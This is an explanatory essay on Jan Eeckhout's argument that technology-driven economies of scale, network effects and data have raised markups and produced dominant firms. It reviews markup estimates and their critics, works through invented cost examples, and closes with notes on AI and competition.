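# Jan Eeckhout on technology, economies of scale and the rise of superstar firms

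## Eeckhout's argument and the rise in markups it explains

Jan Eeckhout is an economist at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona who studies market power and its effects on wages, jobs and growth. In the book *The Profit Paradox* (2021), Eeckhout argues that information technology has let a few firms dominate their markets since about 1980, and that these firms keep too much of the gain.

Eeckhout's argument starts with the fixed cost of new technology, which does not grow with output. A firm has to write the software or build the warehouse network before its first sale. The technology then lowers the firm's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Each additional sale also spreads the fixed cost over more units, so average cost falls as output grows, which economists call economies of scale. This favors the firm that is already large, because a newcomer would have to pay the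 same fixed cost with fewer customers to recover it from. Amazon is one of Eeckhout's examples. Much of the spending is intangible investment, spending on lasting assets without physical form, such as software, research, brands and organization. In some markets there is also a network effect, where the service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, which makes the leader even harder to catch.

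Who gets the savings depends on how many rivals are left. Suppose one more unit of a product costs $10 to make and sells for $12, and new technology cuts the leading firm's marginal cost to $6. If several rivals had the same technology, competition would push the price down almost as far as the cost. If none has it, the leader can charge $9, undercut every firm whose costs are still $10, and keep part of the saving. This is incomplete pass-through, a price cut smaller than the fall in cost. Customers pay a quarter less, yet the leader's markup, its price divided by its marginal cost, has risen from 1.2 to 1.5. The leader has gained market power, the ability to keep its price above marginal cost without losing its customers to rivals. Because markups can rise while prices fall, shoppers have little reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

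If the argument is right, the average markup should have risen since 1980, and a small number of very productive firms should account for most of the rise. David Autor and coauthors call these firms, which take a large and growing share of their industry's sales, superstar firms. Testing this prediction requires an estimate of markups across the whole economy, which is difficult because companies do not publish their marginal costs.

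### How to estimate a markup from company accounts

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, used a method that goes back to work by the economist Robert Hall in the 1980s. They assume that firms minimize their costs and can freely adjust at least one input within the year. From that it follows that

markup = output elasticity of the variable input × (sales ÷ spending on that input)

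A variable input is one the firm can change at short notice, such as materials. Its output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of it and changes nothing else. Sales and spending come straight from the accounts.

A hypothetical firm sells 10 million units at $10 each, for sales of $100 million, and spends $60 million on variable inputs with an output elasticity of 0.85. Using 1% more of the inputs would cost $600,000 and yield 0.85% more output, or 85,000 units, so the marginal cost is about $7.06 per unit. The markup is $10 divided by $7.06, or 1.42. The formula gives the same answer without the price or the number of units: 0.85 × (100 ÷ 60) = 1.42. If the firm could get the same sales from $50 million of inputs with the same elasticity, the markup would be 1.70. The method is convenient because it works for both a brewery and a software company,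 without a model of how either competes or what its customers want.

The weak spot is the elasticity, which economists have to estimate statistically. They need the elasticity of physical output, but accounts record revenue. Bond, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic*, show that the elasticity of revenue is not a valid substitute. In the example, the firm has to lower its price to sell more, so if it maximizes profit, it expands until the last 1% of its inputs, which costs $600,000, adds only $600,000 of revenue, or 0.6% of sales. Using 0.6 in the formula instead of 0.85 gives a markup of exactly 1, and the result would be the same for any profit-maximizing firm, however much market power it had.

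This is a serious problem for estimating the level of markups, but less clearly one for estimating their trend. When De Loecker and colleagues fixed the elasticity at 0.85 for every firm and every year, the average markup followed much the same path as in their main estimate. The rise therefore comes from the ratio of sales to spending, which does not have to be estimated. Interpreting it as a rise in markups requires assuming that the true elasticity stayed roughly constant.

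### The rise since 1980

De Loecker and colleagues applied the formula to publicly traded US firms from 1955 to 2016, using Compustat, a database of company accounts. These firms are few but large, and account for 29% of private-sector employment. The researchers used cost of goods sold, which covers materials, production labor and energy, as the variable input. They estimated elasticities by sector and year, and weighted each firm by its sales.

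The average markup fell from 1.34 in the 1960s to 1.21 in 1980, then rose to 1.61 in 2016. (*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker and Eeckhout, 2017), an earlier version, reported a rise from 1.18 to 1.67.) The median markup did not change, but the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5.

The average markup can rise this much while the median stays the same because the average is weighted by sales. If firms with a markup of 1.2 make 90% of sales and one firm with a markup of 2.0 makes the other 10%, the average is 1.28. If the high-markup firm then grows to 40% of sales, the average rises to 1.52, although no firm has changed its markup and the median is still 1.2. Economists call this shift of sales between firms reallocation, and De Loecker and colleagues estimate that it accounts for about two thirds of the rise since 1980. Most of the rest comes from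 firms raising their own markups, and some comes from firms entering and leaving the data.

Nearly all of the rise in markups happened within industries. Technology companies did not stand out, though the authors had expected them to. This fits Eeckhout's argument, since retailers and brewers use information technology too. The formula also ties markups to the labor share, the part of income paid to workers. If the elasticity is unchanged, a higher markup means that a smaller part of sales goes to variable inputs, including labor.

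Markups can rise without profits rising, because firms also have to recover their fixed costs, which Eeckhout says have grown. De Loecker and colleagues found that overhead rose from 15% to 21% of total cost. They also calculated the profit rate, meaning sales minus all costs, including overhead and capital, as a share of sales. It rose from about 1% in 1980 to about 8% in 2016, so the higher markups more than covered the extra overhead. The firms with the most overhead had the highest profits.

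The profit estimate is less certain than the markup estimate because it depends on the assumed cost of capital. Eeckhout and his co-authors assumed 12% a year for depreciation and risk together, on top of a real interest rate. By contrast, *Rising Market Power Since the 1970s Has Not Resulted in Greater Profit* (2023), a note from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that Thomas Hasenzagl and Luis Pérez of the University of Minnesota found no increase in the profit share between 1970 and 2020. If they are right, rising fixed costs may have absorbed the extra margin. The first half of Eeckhout's argument could still hold, but the finding would cast doubt on his claim that the winning firms keep a good part of the savings.

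On causes, the 2020 paper takes no side. Its authors call themselves "agnostic" about where the rise in market power came from.

### The dispute over costs and missing firms

Cost of goods sold leaves out advertising, rent, head-office salaries and the pay of sales staff. Accountants book these as selling, general and administrative expenses, and De Loecker and colleagues treat them as overhead. Some are surely variable costs, because a firm that wants to sell 10% more may well need more sales staff. If companies have shifted spending from production to sales, cost of goods sold shrinks relative to sales and the formula gives a higher markup, even though no company has changed its pricing.

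Earlier critics, including James Traina, changed the method and generally found smaller increases. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) kept the method and checked the data. They circulated their comment, which has the same title as the 2020 article, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, in September 2025, issued it as NBER working paper 34513 that November, and revised it in February 2026. They found that the code behind the 2020 results drops every observation that lacks a figure for capital (33,422 observations) or overhead (a further 63,572). These observations make up 27% of the data, and the article does not mention dropping them. Ford, Citigroup, Delta and UPS are among the companies that have not consistently reported overhead.

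With the missing observations restored, the average markup rises slowly until 2008 and then sharply, ending near the original figure. Almost all of the late rise comes from finance and insurance, where the formula doesn't work. Compustat counts a lender's interest income as sales but usually leaves its interest payments out of cost of goods sold. As a result, the estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rises from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. A fair comparison therefore leaves finance out. The missing entries had already removed 89% of the sector, measured by sales, from the original sample.

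| | De Loecker and colleagues | Benkard and colleagues, without finance |
|---|---|---|
| Average markup | 1.21 in 1980, 1.61 in 2016 | just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s, about 1.35 in 2016 |
| Median markup | unchanged | slightly down |
| Top of the distribution | sharply up | up about half as much |
| Markups within existing firms | up | down |
| Reallocation to high-markup firms | yes, about two thirds of the rise | yes, more than offsetting the fall within firms |

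The original authors replied in October 2025. The Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) reproduces the reply's abstract and summarizes the first version of the rejoinder in *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*. According to the reply, the critics' result comes entirely from outliers in one industry, pharmaceuticals, where some small firms report costs but hardly any sales. These firms distort the elasticity for a whole sector of manufacturing, which in turn distorts the average for the economy. The authors say their original findings hold once the outliers are dealt with.

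In the rejoinder, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu answer that dropping the disputed firms still leaves a rise only half as large as the original. They also removed the whole pharmaceutical industry, and the result hardly changed. They explain that the industry has outliers in both directions and that the reply drops only the ones with low markups. The rejoinder is more convincing on this point, because if a handful of drug start-ups were responsible for the gap, removing their entire industry should have restored the original figure. Estimates of the increase therefore range from 40 points in the original, to about 20 with the disputed drug firms left out, to roughly 5 in the critics' preferred sample.

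The original sample, which leaves out firms that report no overhead, may be easier to defend than either side has argued. Benkard and colleagues found no good reason to exclude these firms, and US accounting rules do not require a separate line for overhead. But they also found that these firms have higher cost of goods sold than others, and that the gap has widened. A company that reports no overhead still has some, and may include it in cost of goods sold. Its measured markup would then be too low relative to other firms', and increasingly so as overhead grows. If this conjecture is right, the dispute over excluded firms is largely the same as the older one over which costs are variable.

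Census data do not settle the matter. De Loecker and colleagues used them as a check and found the same pattern, with the average markup in manufacturing rising from about 1.55 in 1977 to about 1.8. When the series are rescaled to a common starting point, however, that increase is closer to the one in the critics' full sample than to the one in the original sample. In wholesale trade, the census-based markup falls from 14 to 6 between 1982 and 2012 while the Compustat markup stays flat at about 1.15, and a markup as high as 14 is itself hard to interpret.

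The size of the measured rise also depends on how firms are weighted. A firm with a high markup has large sales relative to its inputs, so weighting by sales gives it more influence on the average than weighting by costs would. De Loecker and colleagues acknowledge that cost weights give a smaller rise, but they prefer sales weights because cost weights would hide much of the reallocation they want to measure. Benkard and colleagues find little or no rise in the full sample when they weight by costs.

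The size of the rise in markups is now in serious doubt, but the reallocation is not, and reallocation is the evidence that matters most to Eeckhout's argument about technology. Benkard and colleagues think their results fit a shift toward more capital-intensive technologies, or toward less competitive new markets, better than a general weakening of competition. Their finding that existing firms' markups fell on average is harder to reconcile with a leading firm keeping part of each cost saving, although the leaders could be an exception to the average, and markups at the top of the distribution still pulled away from the rest. The wider case for rising market power does not rest on this one paper. On the website ProMarket, Baker and Scott Morton answer two other skeptical papers, one by Miller and one by Yurukoglu with Carl Shapiro, and point to several studies with different methods and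 weaknesses.

In *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a survey for the *Annual Review of Economics*, De Loecker and Eeckhout keep the original interpretation. They attribute the rise in markups largely to reallocation and to a fall in the share of sales that firms spend on variable inputs, and they find that output elasticities have not risen. Whether a falling share implies a higher markup depends on the elasticity. In the earlier example, spending on inputs fell from $60 million to $50 million on sales of $100 million, and the markup rose from 1.42 to 1.70. If new technology had also lowered the elasticity from 0.85 to 0.71, the markup would have stayed at 1.42, and the lower spending would reflect a change in production methods rather than more market power. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger found very little change in their elasticities over time. Benkard and colleagues note that studies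 estimating elasticities directly from census data find a smaller rise in markups.

Technology could have caused the rise in markups even though the elasticity is stable. The elasticity describes how output responds to materials and labor, while Eeckhout's argument concerns fixed costs and the productivity gap between the leading firm and the others. Both can grow without changing the elasticity. The survey also includes a warning about averages, because the same aggregate markup can go with quite different levels of output and welfare, depending on how markups and productivity are spread across firms.

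## How high fixed costs leave room for only one Amazon

Amazon keeps its prices low, although people expect a monopolist to raise them. In *The Profit Paradox*, Eeckhout attributes both the low prices and the lack of competition to the same cause. Amazon has spent so much on warehouses, logistics and software that it can deliver goods more cheaply than any competitor. But a half-empty warehouse costs nearly as much to run as a full one, and a van costs little more to run when it delivers ten parcels to a street instead of one. The network pays off only at a huge volume of sales, so "there is not enough space for two Amazons". Firms compete hard to reach that volume, and the competition ends once one of them does.

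Eeckhout compares this with the years around 1900, when electricity, oil, railways and the telephone transformed the economy, and the companies behind them used the technology to keep competitors out. The railway is the closest parallel to Amazon. A railway company must lay all its track before the first train runs, but after that another ton of freight costs little to carry. A second line between the same two towns would double the cost of the track without adding any freight. Eeckhout (2026) notes in the lecture *Dominant Firms in the Digital Age* that electricity, the telegraph and railways are all regulated utilities now, but that it took two wars and the Great Depression to undo their market power. But Congress freed US railways from most price controls in 1980, and oil never became a utility, since the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

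### A worked example

The earlier example, in which a leader's marginal cost fell from $10 to $6, left out the cost of building the new technology. This second invented example includes it. Firms using the old technology have a marginal cost of $10 and no fixed cost, and they charge $12. The new technology has a fixed cost of $300 million a year and a marginal cost of $5. For simplicity, customers buy 100 million units a year whatever the price.

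| | Old technology | New technology, one firm | New technology, two equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $12 | $9 | $9 |
| Marginal cost | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Markup | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average cost | $10 | $8 | $11 |
| Profit per firm | $2 a unit | $100 million | loss of $100 million |

The price has fallen by 25% and marginal cost by 50%, so the markup has gone up by half.

If a rival built the same network and took half the customers, it would have only 50 million units over which to spread its $300 million in fixed costs. Each firm's average cost would then be $11, and at a price of $9 each would lose $100 million. Even at $10, the price at which firms with the old technology could start to compete again, each would lose $50 million. A rival that foresees these losses stays out, so the leader can keep its position without doing anything underhand.

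However, whether there is room for only one Amazon depends on how large the fixed cost is relative to demand. At a price of $9, a firm covers its fixed cost once it sells 75 million units, so a market of 150 million units would have room for two firms and a market of 300 million for four.

The example also shows how far a markup can overstate profit. A firm that sells for $9 what costs $5 to make appears to keep 44 cents of every dollar of sales. It actually keeps 11 cents, because 33 cents go toward the fixed cost. The markup can be split into two ratios:

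markup = (average cost ÷ marginal cost) × (price ÷ average cost)

The markup is the ratio of price to marginal cost. It can be calculated by multiplying the ratio of average to marginal cost, which measures economies of scale, by the ratio of price to average cost, which measures profitability. This gives 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 with the old technology and 1.6 × 1.125 = 1.8 with the new. The whole increase in the markup therefore comes from economies of scale, and profit falls from 17% of sales to 11%. Because markups can rise while profits fall, the disagreement over whether profits have risen matters a lot for Eeckhout's argument.

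US banks are a real case much like the example. According to *Fixed Costs in the U.S. Banking System*, a 2026 working paper, fixed costs rose from 37% to 62% of the banks' noninterest expenses between 1995 and 2026, while marginal and average operating costs fell. Banks also narrowed their loan spreads, roughly the price borrowers pay for the bank's services, yet the estimated markup on loans rose by 21 percentage points. The changes were largest at large banks. The US still has thousands of banks, though, so rising fixed costs can push up markups without reducing a market to one firm.

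### How leading firms raise their own fixed costs

Much of the fixed cost in Eeckhout's argument is intangible investment rather than physical assets such as warehouses. A company pays once to develop a program that plans delivery routes and can then use it in one warehouse or a thousand at almost no extra cost. Brands and management systems work in a similar way.

This kind of investment is hard to see in company accounts. A company records a new warehouse as an asset and spreads its cost over many years, but it records most spending on intangibles as an expense of the current year, much of it under selling, general and administrative expenses. In a passage quoted by the economist Timothy Taylor on his blog, Conversable Economist, Eeckhout lists research, advertising and managers' salaries among these expenses and says that economists often interpret them as fixed costs or intangibles. On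 this reading, their growth is a source of economies of scale. But these expenses are a rough measure of fixed costs, because they include some variable costs, and a rough measure of investment, because they include office rent, which buys nothing lasting.

If more firms pay large fixed costs and only a few win their markets, more firms should lose money. In *The Rise of Negative Earnings and Demand Shifting Investment*, Gosselin and Zhang (2026) find that a growing share of US companies reported losses between 1980 and 2019, and that losses at listed companies became more likely to persist from one year to the next. Over the same period, spending moved away from production costs, and the gaps in sales and earnings between firms widened. These trends fit Eeckhout's argument, although investors' growing patience with young, unprofitable companies could also explain part of the pattern.

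The economist John Sutton argued in two books, published in 1991 and 2001, that leading firms often choose how large their fixed costs are, beyond what the technology requires. They spend on research or advertising to make their products cheaper or more attractive, and they cannot recover the money if they leave the market. When the market grows, the leaders can spend more, so growth need not make room for new firms.

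Suppose demand in the example grows to 160 million units. Two firms could now each sell 80 million units at $9 and make $20 million. But the leader could spend another $30 million a year on faster delivery, which any rival would have to match to win customers. A rival would then lose $10 million a year, so it would stay out, and the leader would make $310 million instead of $20 million. The spending would pay off for the leader even if customers hardly cared about faster delivery.

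Bao and Eeckhout (2023), in *Killer Innovation*, build a model of the US economy on Sutton's idea. In each market a leader invests first, which makes it more productive. Potential entrants see how productive the leader has become and decide whether to invest and enter. Then all the firms in the market choose how much to produce. Normally a firm would invest until one more dollar of investment brought in only one more dollar of profit. The leader has a reason to invest more than that, because its profit jumps each time its investment deters another entrant. In the simplest version of the model, the leader invests just enough to keep every entrant out.

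Dominance by one firm is not necessarily bad for society. A leader may invest too little because it ignores what customers gain from its innovations, or too much because it ignores the harm to other firms and wants to deter entry. Using data on listed companies, Bao and Eeckhout conclude that large firms invest too much, while small firms invest too little or never enter. They estimate that the share of markets with a dominant leader rose from 30.1% in 2000 to 78.6% in 2005 and then stayed near 80%. The efficiency loss grew from about 2% in 1980 to between 15% and 30% in 2019.

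The mechanism is more believable than these numbers. The estimated jump in dominance falls in the early 2000s, but De Loecker and colleagues say markups stagnated in the 2000s. Even the low end of the estimated loss is nearly twice the 8% of GDP that Eeckhout gave in the 2026 lecture as the total cost of market power. The February 2023 draft is also labelled "preliminary and incomplete". Bao lists a March 2023 draft on a personal website, and EconPapers' list of Eeckhout's publications, *Details about Jan Eeckhout*, did not include the paper in early December 2026.

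In the draft's model, a 10% tax on the profits of incumbent firms would have raised welfare by 5.3% in 2019, while a 10% subsidy for entrants would have reduced it, because more firms would enter but each would invest less. In the 2026 lecture, by contrast, Eeckhout says that taxes can redistribute the gains from market power but cannot remove the inefficiency. The two positions are compatible only if much of the inefficiency comes from the leaders investing too much, which a profit tax discourages.

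### Evidence that economies of scale have grown

In his 2026 lecture, Eeckhout says that firms' fixed costs have risen by 40% and their returns to scale have risen from 1 to 1.05. The slides give no source for the 40%, but it matches the increase in overhead from 15% to 21% of total cost that De Loecker and colleagues reported. If that is the source, the 40% is an increase in overhead's share of total cost, and it depends on treating overhead as fixed.

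Returns to scale measure how much a firm's output rises when it uses 1% more of every input. If output rises by 1%, returns to scale are 1, and if it rises by 1.05%, they are 1.05. This small difference matters because some firms are hundreds of times larger than their competitors. With returns to scale of 1.05 and the same input prices, a firm that produces ten times as much as its competitor has unit costs about 10% lower, and one that produces a hundred times as much has unit costs about 20% lower.

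Returns to scale are the sum of the output elasticities of all inputs, while the markup formula uses the elasticity of only one variable input. Suppose the elasticity is 0.85 for variable inputs and 0.15 for capital, which gives returns to scale of 1. If the elasticity for capital rises to 0.20, returns to scale rise to 1.05, but the elasticity in the markup formula is still 0.85. De Loecker and Eeckhout's statement that output elasticities have not risen therefore does not contradict the rising returns to scale in Eeckhout's lecture.

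Chiavari (2024), in *Customer Accumulation, Returns to Scale, and Secular Trends*, finds the same increase in returns to scale as the lecture, from about 1 in 1980 to about 1.05 in 2014, mostly within sectors. This is only partly independent support for Eeckhout, because Chiavari uses the same database of listed companies as De Loecker and colleagues and borrows part of their method. The database records revenue rather than physical output, and it omits smaller unlisted companies, which may have seen little or no increase. Kariel and Savagar (2026), in *Scale Economies and Aggregate Productivity*, cite two US studies that disagree, one that finds slightly decreasing returns to scale in manufacturing and another that finds a decline between 1982 and 2007.

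Chiavari also builds a model, in which higher returns to scale reduce marginal cost most at firms that are already large. These firms pass on part of the saving, keep the rest as a higher markup, and spend more on winning customers, which makes it harder for new firms to get started. The model explains a substantial part of the rise in markups and of the 33% fall in the rate at which new firms enter, although it fits the years after 2000 better than the earlier ones. Unlike in *Killer Innovation*, the outcome is efficient, given how costly it is for firms and customers to find each other. Growing economies of scale can thus produce superstar firms with or without a loss to society.

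Kariel and Savagar study why growing economies of scale have not made the UK economy more productive, as one would expect if production moved to the best firms and the weakest closed. In data covering about 50,000 firms a year from 1997 to 2021, they find rising returns to scale, and separate data show rising fixed costs, yet productivity growth has been weak since 2007. They blame rising markups, which let an inefficient firm earn more on each sale and cover its fixed costs for longer. Efficient firms, meanwhile, sell less than they would at lower prices and make less use of their scale. In their model, UK productivity would have been about 20% higher if markups had not risen.

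This is nearly the opposite of the Amazon story, in which scale drives weaker firms out. The results differ because the main version of the model gives every firm the same markup, so an increase helps the weakest firms as well as the best. In the US, the increase was concentrated at the top and the median markup barely moved, so weak firms probably got much less protection.

### Amazon's rivals and the case against break-ups

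Amazon may have more competition than Eeckhout suggests. The economist Preston McAfee, whom Timothy Taylor quotes on his blog Conversable Economist, points out that it competes with Walmart in retail, with Microsoft and Google in cloud computing, and with Netflix and Disney in streaming. Taylor adds that America Online and MySpace also once seemed dominant. He thinks it is desirable for a firm to invest in cutting its costs, and that customers get lower prices as a result.

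Eeckhout agrees about the prices. In the essay *Dominant firms in the digital age* (Eeckhout, 2022), he argues that most of these firms became dominant by lowering prices, while their costs fell even further. A low price therefore doesn't prove that there is competition. This is a good answer, but the harm to customers is smaller than the markup suggests. In the worked example, the leader charges $4 more than its marginal cost, but it could not cover its fixed cost at any price below $8, so customers overpay by at most $1.

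Eeckhout's argument is weaker at explaining Amazon's rivals. Microsoft and Google have paid for their own data centers, and Walmart for its own warehouses. If they can all cover their fixed costs, their markets have room for more than one firm. Markups can still be high in such a market, because a few large firms may not have to pass all of their cost savings on to customers. Measuring how much of its savings Amazon keeps would require an estimate of its marginal cost.

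Even where one firm dominates, Eeckhout usually opposes breaking it up. Amazon's prices are low because it is large, and dividing it would destroy that advantage. In the example, two half-sized firms would spend $1.1 billion to supply what one firm supplies for $800 million. They would have to charge at least $11 to survive, while the monopolist charges $9. Similarly, in the banking paper's model, more competition increases lending but makes it less efficient and leads banks to take more risk. Eeckhout makes an exception for Facebook, and in the 2026 lecture he is more open to break-ups in general, with a slide that reads "Split up firms? Maybe". The objection also applies only to cutting one network in two. Separating Amazon's cloud business from its store, for example, would not require a second set of warehouses.

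Taylor opposes break-ups too, and would rather help other firms adopt the leaders' methods. Eeckhout wants more intervention. He would keep the network whole but require its owner to let competitors use it, or regulate the owner as a utility. If a regulator set the price at $5, the marginal cost in the example, the firm would lose its entire $300 million fixed cost. At $8 it would break even, and customers would save $100 million a year without anyone having to build a second network. But a company that expected only to break even would have had little reason to build the first network.

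## How network effects and data protect Facebook, and whether AI is similar

Amazon's size lowers its costs, while Facebook's size matters more to its users. People join a social network to reach other people, so a rival with a better design but few members has little to offer them. Eeckhout also gives the example of eBay, where buyers come because there are many sellers and sellers come because there are many buyers. A new site has to attract both at once.

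Suppose a user has 50 friends on an established network, and she values being able to reach each one at 20 cents a month, or $10 in all. A new network has better features, worth an extra $5 a month to each user. If everyone moved, each user would be $5 a month better off. But if she moves alone, she gains $5 and loses $10, so she stays, and her friends stay for the same reason. She would be better off moving only after at least 13 of them had gone. The established network therefore keeps its users even though it has no cost advantage.

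If she can use both networks, however, she gets the new features without losing contact with anyone. Opening a second account is usually free and takes a few minutes. Network effects therefore protect a company less when people can easily use several services at once.

Eeckhout distinguishes competition for a market from competition in it. Firms compete for the market while users are still choosing a network, and may offer a free or very cheap service to attract them. Once one firm has won, it faces little competition in the market. In *Monopolis i competència a l'era digital*, the text of an October 2023 lecture, Eeckhout (2024) points out that a single network is also the most useful arrangement for its users. But a monopolist charges more than a competitive market would allow. Facebook's basic service is free, so any excess has to appear elsewhere, such as in what advertisers pay or how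 much personal data users give up.

Eeckhout says Facebook should never have merged with Instagram and WhatsApp and should still be split up. He usually opposes break-ups and does not explain this exception in detail, but it fits his argument. Instagram and WhatsApp had their own apps and users when Facebook bought them in 2012 and 2014. Selling them would leave each network whole, so users would keep their contacts. The purchases also removed two companies that might later have competed with Facebook.

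In November 2025, however, a US federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to undo the purchases. The judge ruled that the agency had not shown that Meta (formerly Facebook) still held a monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube compete for the same users. The ruling concerned Meta's current position, not whether the purchases reduced competition when they happened.

### Opening a network to rivals

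Where a break-up would destroy economies of scale, Eeckhout prefers interoperability, a rule or technical standard that lets competitors connect to or use an incumbent's network. In the 2026 lecture, he describes this as separating the network from its operators. Interoperability could let people who join a new social network keep exchanging messages with friends on the old one. The user in the example would then keep all 50 contacts and gain $5, so she would move at once.

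Eeckhout uses mobile phones as an example in a summary of *The Profit Paradox*, where he says that a US plan from AT&T costs more than twice as much as one from the Spanish operator Movistar. He uses the same phone with both, the companies have similar technology, and by his figures their markets are of similar size, about 360 million people in the US and 400 million in Europe. He attributes the price difference to a European rule that makes the owner of a cell tower let competitors use it for a fee, so a new operator can enter the market without a huge investment.

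In the earlier cost example, the leader has a fixed cost of $300 million and a marginal cost of $5, and sells 100 million units at $9. Suppose a regulator makes the leader open its network for a fee of $3 a unit. A rival pays the fee plus the same $5 marginal cost, so its unit cost is $8, and competition can push the price from $9 towards $8. The leader has no reason to go below $8, because it would earn more from the rival's fee than from making the sale itself. At $8 it recovers its fixed cost however many customers it loses to the rival.

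The outcome depends on the fee. At $4, the rival's unit cost is $9, so the price does not fall and the leader keeps its profit of $100 million. At $2, the price can fall to $7, but the leader recovers only $200 million of its $300 million, and other companies will hesitate to build networks. The leader would always prefer the higher fee and has money to lobby for it. Eeckhout's 2026 slides show this as a vicious circle in which market power brings profits, profits pay for lobbying, and lobbying produces favorable regulation.

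The two phone plans are weak evidence that access rules lower prices. Eeckhout gives neither the prices nor the data allowances, and the comparison is about five years old. American and Spanish operators also differ in wages, taxes, spectrum costs and the area they cover, and customers with higher incomes may choose more expensive plans. In *Book Review* (Eeckhout, 2021), on Thomas Philippon's *The Great Reversal*, Eeckhout himself objects that prices cannot show market power unless marginal costs are also known. He also finds no evidence that market power has developed differently in Europe than in the US, although an economy-wide average could hide a difference in telecoms.

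Access to towers alone is also an unlikely explanation. Companies such as American Tower and Crown Castle own many of the large US cell towers and rent space on them to competing carriers. A rule that opens the whole network, including its spectrum, would make more of a difference. Spain's regulator introduced such a rule in 2006, requiring the main operators to open their networks to companies without one, but lifted it in 2017, four years before Eeckhout's book appeared. The rule may have helped competition get started, but it cannot have kept Movistar's prices down in 2021. A better test would compare similar plans in countries that introduced or dropped access rules at different times.

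### How data affects costs, output and markups

A large network also collects more data about what its users want. In *Data and markups* (2024), a set of slides on the research described below, Crouzet contrasts an "upbeat" view, that data helps firms plan and reduce risk, with a "morose" view, that it helps them gain or exploit market power. *Data and Market Power* (Eeckhout and Veldkamp, 2021) combines both in one model.

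In the model, firms do not know how much customers will want each product. A firm first decides how much to invest in lowering its marginal cost. It then studies its data, forecasts demand and chooses how much of each product to make. It tries to make the following as large as possible:

expected profit − (price of risk ÷ 2) × variance of profit − cost of the investment

The variance measures how far profit is likely to stray from the forecast. The price of risk measures how much the firm dislikes that uncertainty, for example because investors demand a higher return from risky companies. In the later version, Eeckhout and Veldkamp (2024), in *Data and Markups*, show that the best level of output for a single product is

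output = (expected price − marginal cost) ÷ (price of risk × variance of price + effect of output on price)

The last term reflects market power. A large firm limits its output because producing more would lower the price of everything it sells. Risk enters the formula in the same place, so uncertainty also leads a firm to produce less. Better data reduces the variance, so the firm produces more.

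In an invented example, better data lowers a firm's markup. The firm can sell 1 million units at $13, and the price falls by $1 for each additional million. Its marginal cost is $6. If its data is poor, so that the price of risk times the variance is 2, it makes 2 million units and sells them at $12, a markup of 2.0. With perfect forecasts, it would make 4 million and sell them at $10, a markup of 1.67.

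But a firm that expects to sell more also has more reason to invest in cheaper production. If the investment cuts marginal cost to $4, the firm makes 5 million units and sells them at $9, and the markup rises to 2.25. If marginal cost falls only to $5, the markup is 1.9, lower than with poor data. Data can therefore raise or lower the markup, depending on how much the firm dislikes risk and how cheaply it can reduce its costs. In all these cases, customers pay less than $12.

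Eeckhout and Veldkamp cite two experiments that support parts of this mechanism. In one, managers who received forecasts invested and produced more. In the other, a bank gave small and medium-sized firms information about their competitors' sales, and the firms that used it raised their revenue by 4.5% to 9%. Data can evidently help smaller firms too, so it favors a large firm mainly when rivals cannot get it.

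Data also changes which goods a firm makes. Suppose a clothing company produces two shirts that cost $10 each, and one sells for $12 and the other for $18. If the company cannot predict which will be more popular, it makes equal numbers of both, and its overall markup is 1.5. If it can, and makes three $18 shirts for every $12 shirt, its overall markup is 1.65, although neither shirt's markup has changed. The industry's average markup can rise further, because firms with good data also grow larger and count for more in the average.

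This effect is stronger when economists weight firms by sales than by costs, which offers another explanation for why De Loecker and colleagues found a larger rise with sales weights. According to the revised working-paper abstract of *Data and Markups* (Eeckhout and Veldkamp, 2022), the calibrated model can account for 82% of the growth in the gap between the two averages from 2010 to 2020.

The result complicates Eeckhout's wider argument, because part of the measured rise in markups may come from better forecasting. In 2021, Eeckhout and Veldkamp wrote that data "does grow market power". By 2024 they had changed the title and stressed that data can change markups without changing a firm's power over prices. However, the 2024 model assumes that this power is fixed, to isolate the other effects, so it does not show that data leaves market power unchanged. The model also fixes the number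 of firms, so it can explain why a company with Facebook's data would grow but not why new rivals would stay away.

The 2024 version helps explain why Facebook is free. A firm that learns from each transaction has a reason to charge less to attract more of them, so its customers give it data partly in exchange for a lower price. Eeckhout and Veldkamp call this data barter and relate it to free digital services. A firm can therefore have a lot of market power even if its service is free. Data helps firms make more of what people want, but customers may be worse off if one firm has far more data than its competitors.

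### Eeckhout's comments on AI

In the October 2023 lecture, Eeckhout said that Inditex, the Spanish clothing company that owns Zara, uses AI heavily in logistics, production and learning what customers want. He gave it as an example of how new technology strengthens dominant firms outside the technology sector. This fits his model with Veldkamp well, since a clothing company that can predict demand can make more of what will sell.

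Eeckhout was more explicit in a Kent Clark Center survey of economists in Europe and the US, conducted after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He wrote that AI technologies have returns to scale and network effects at a global level. He added that data is non-rival, meaning one firm's use does not use it up, but its owner can still exclude others. He expected any new entrants to replace the incumbents and become even more dominant, rather than increase competition. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics disagreed, pointing to open-source models, the difficulty of protecting innovations and the low cost of adapting an existing model.

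Eeckhout's slides for the January 2026 lecture do not mention AI, so applying his full argument to today's AI developers is partly an inference. Training a leading model is a large fixed cost, much like building a warehouse network. Network effects look weaker than Facebook's, because a chatbot is about as useful whether or not a user's friends use it. But its developer may learn from users' conversations and improve the product, so having more users could still be an advantage.

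### Evidence from 2026

Companies that use AI may face different competition from companies that develop it. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper published in July, finds no significant link between adopting non-generative AI and increases in market power. Non-generative AI includes tools that forecast demand or plan deliveries, so this finding counts against Eeckhout's interpretation of Inditex, although an average across many firms could hide gains by a few leaders. The paper has only descriptive evidence on generative AI, which produces text or images. This evidence suggests opportunities for smaller firms but also advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities.

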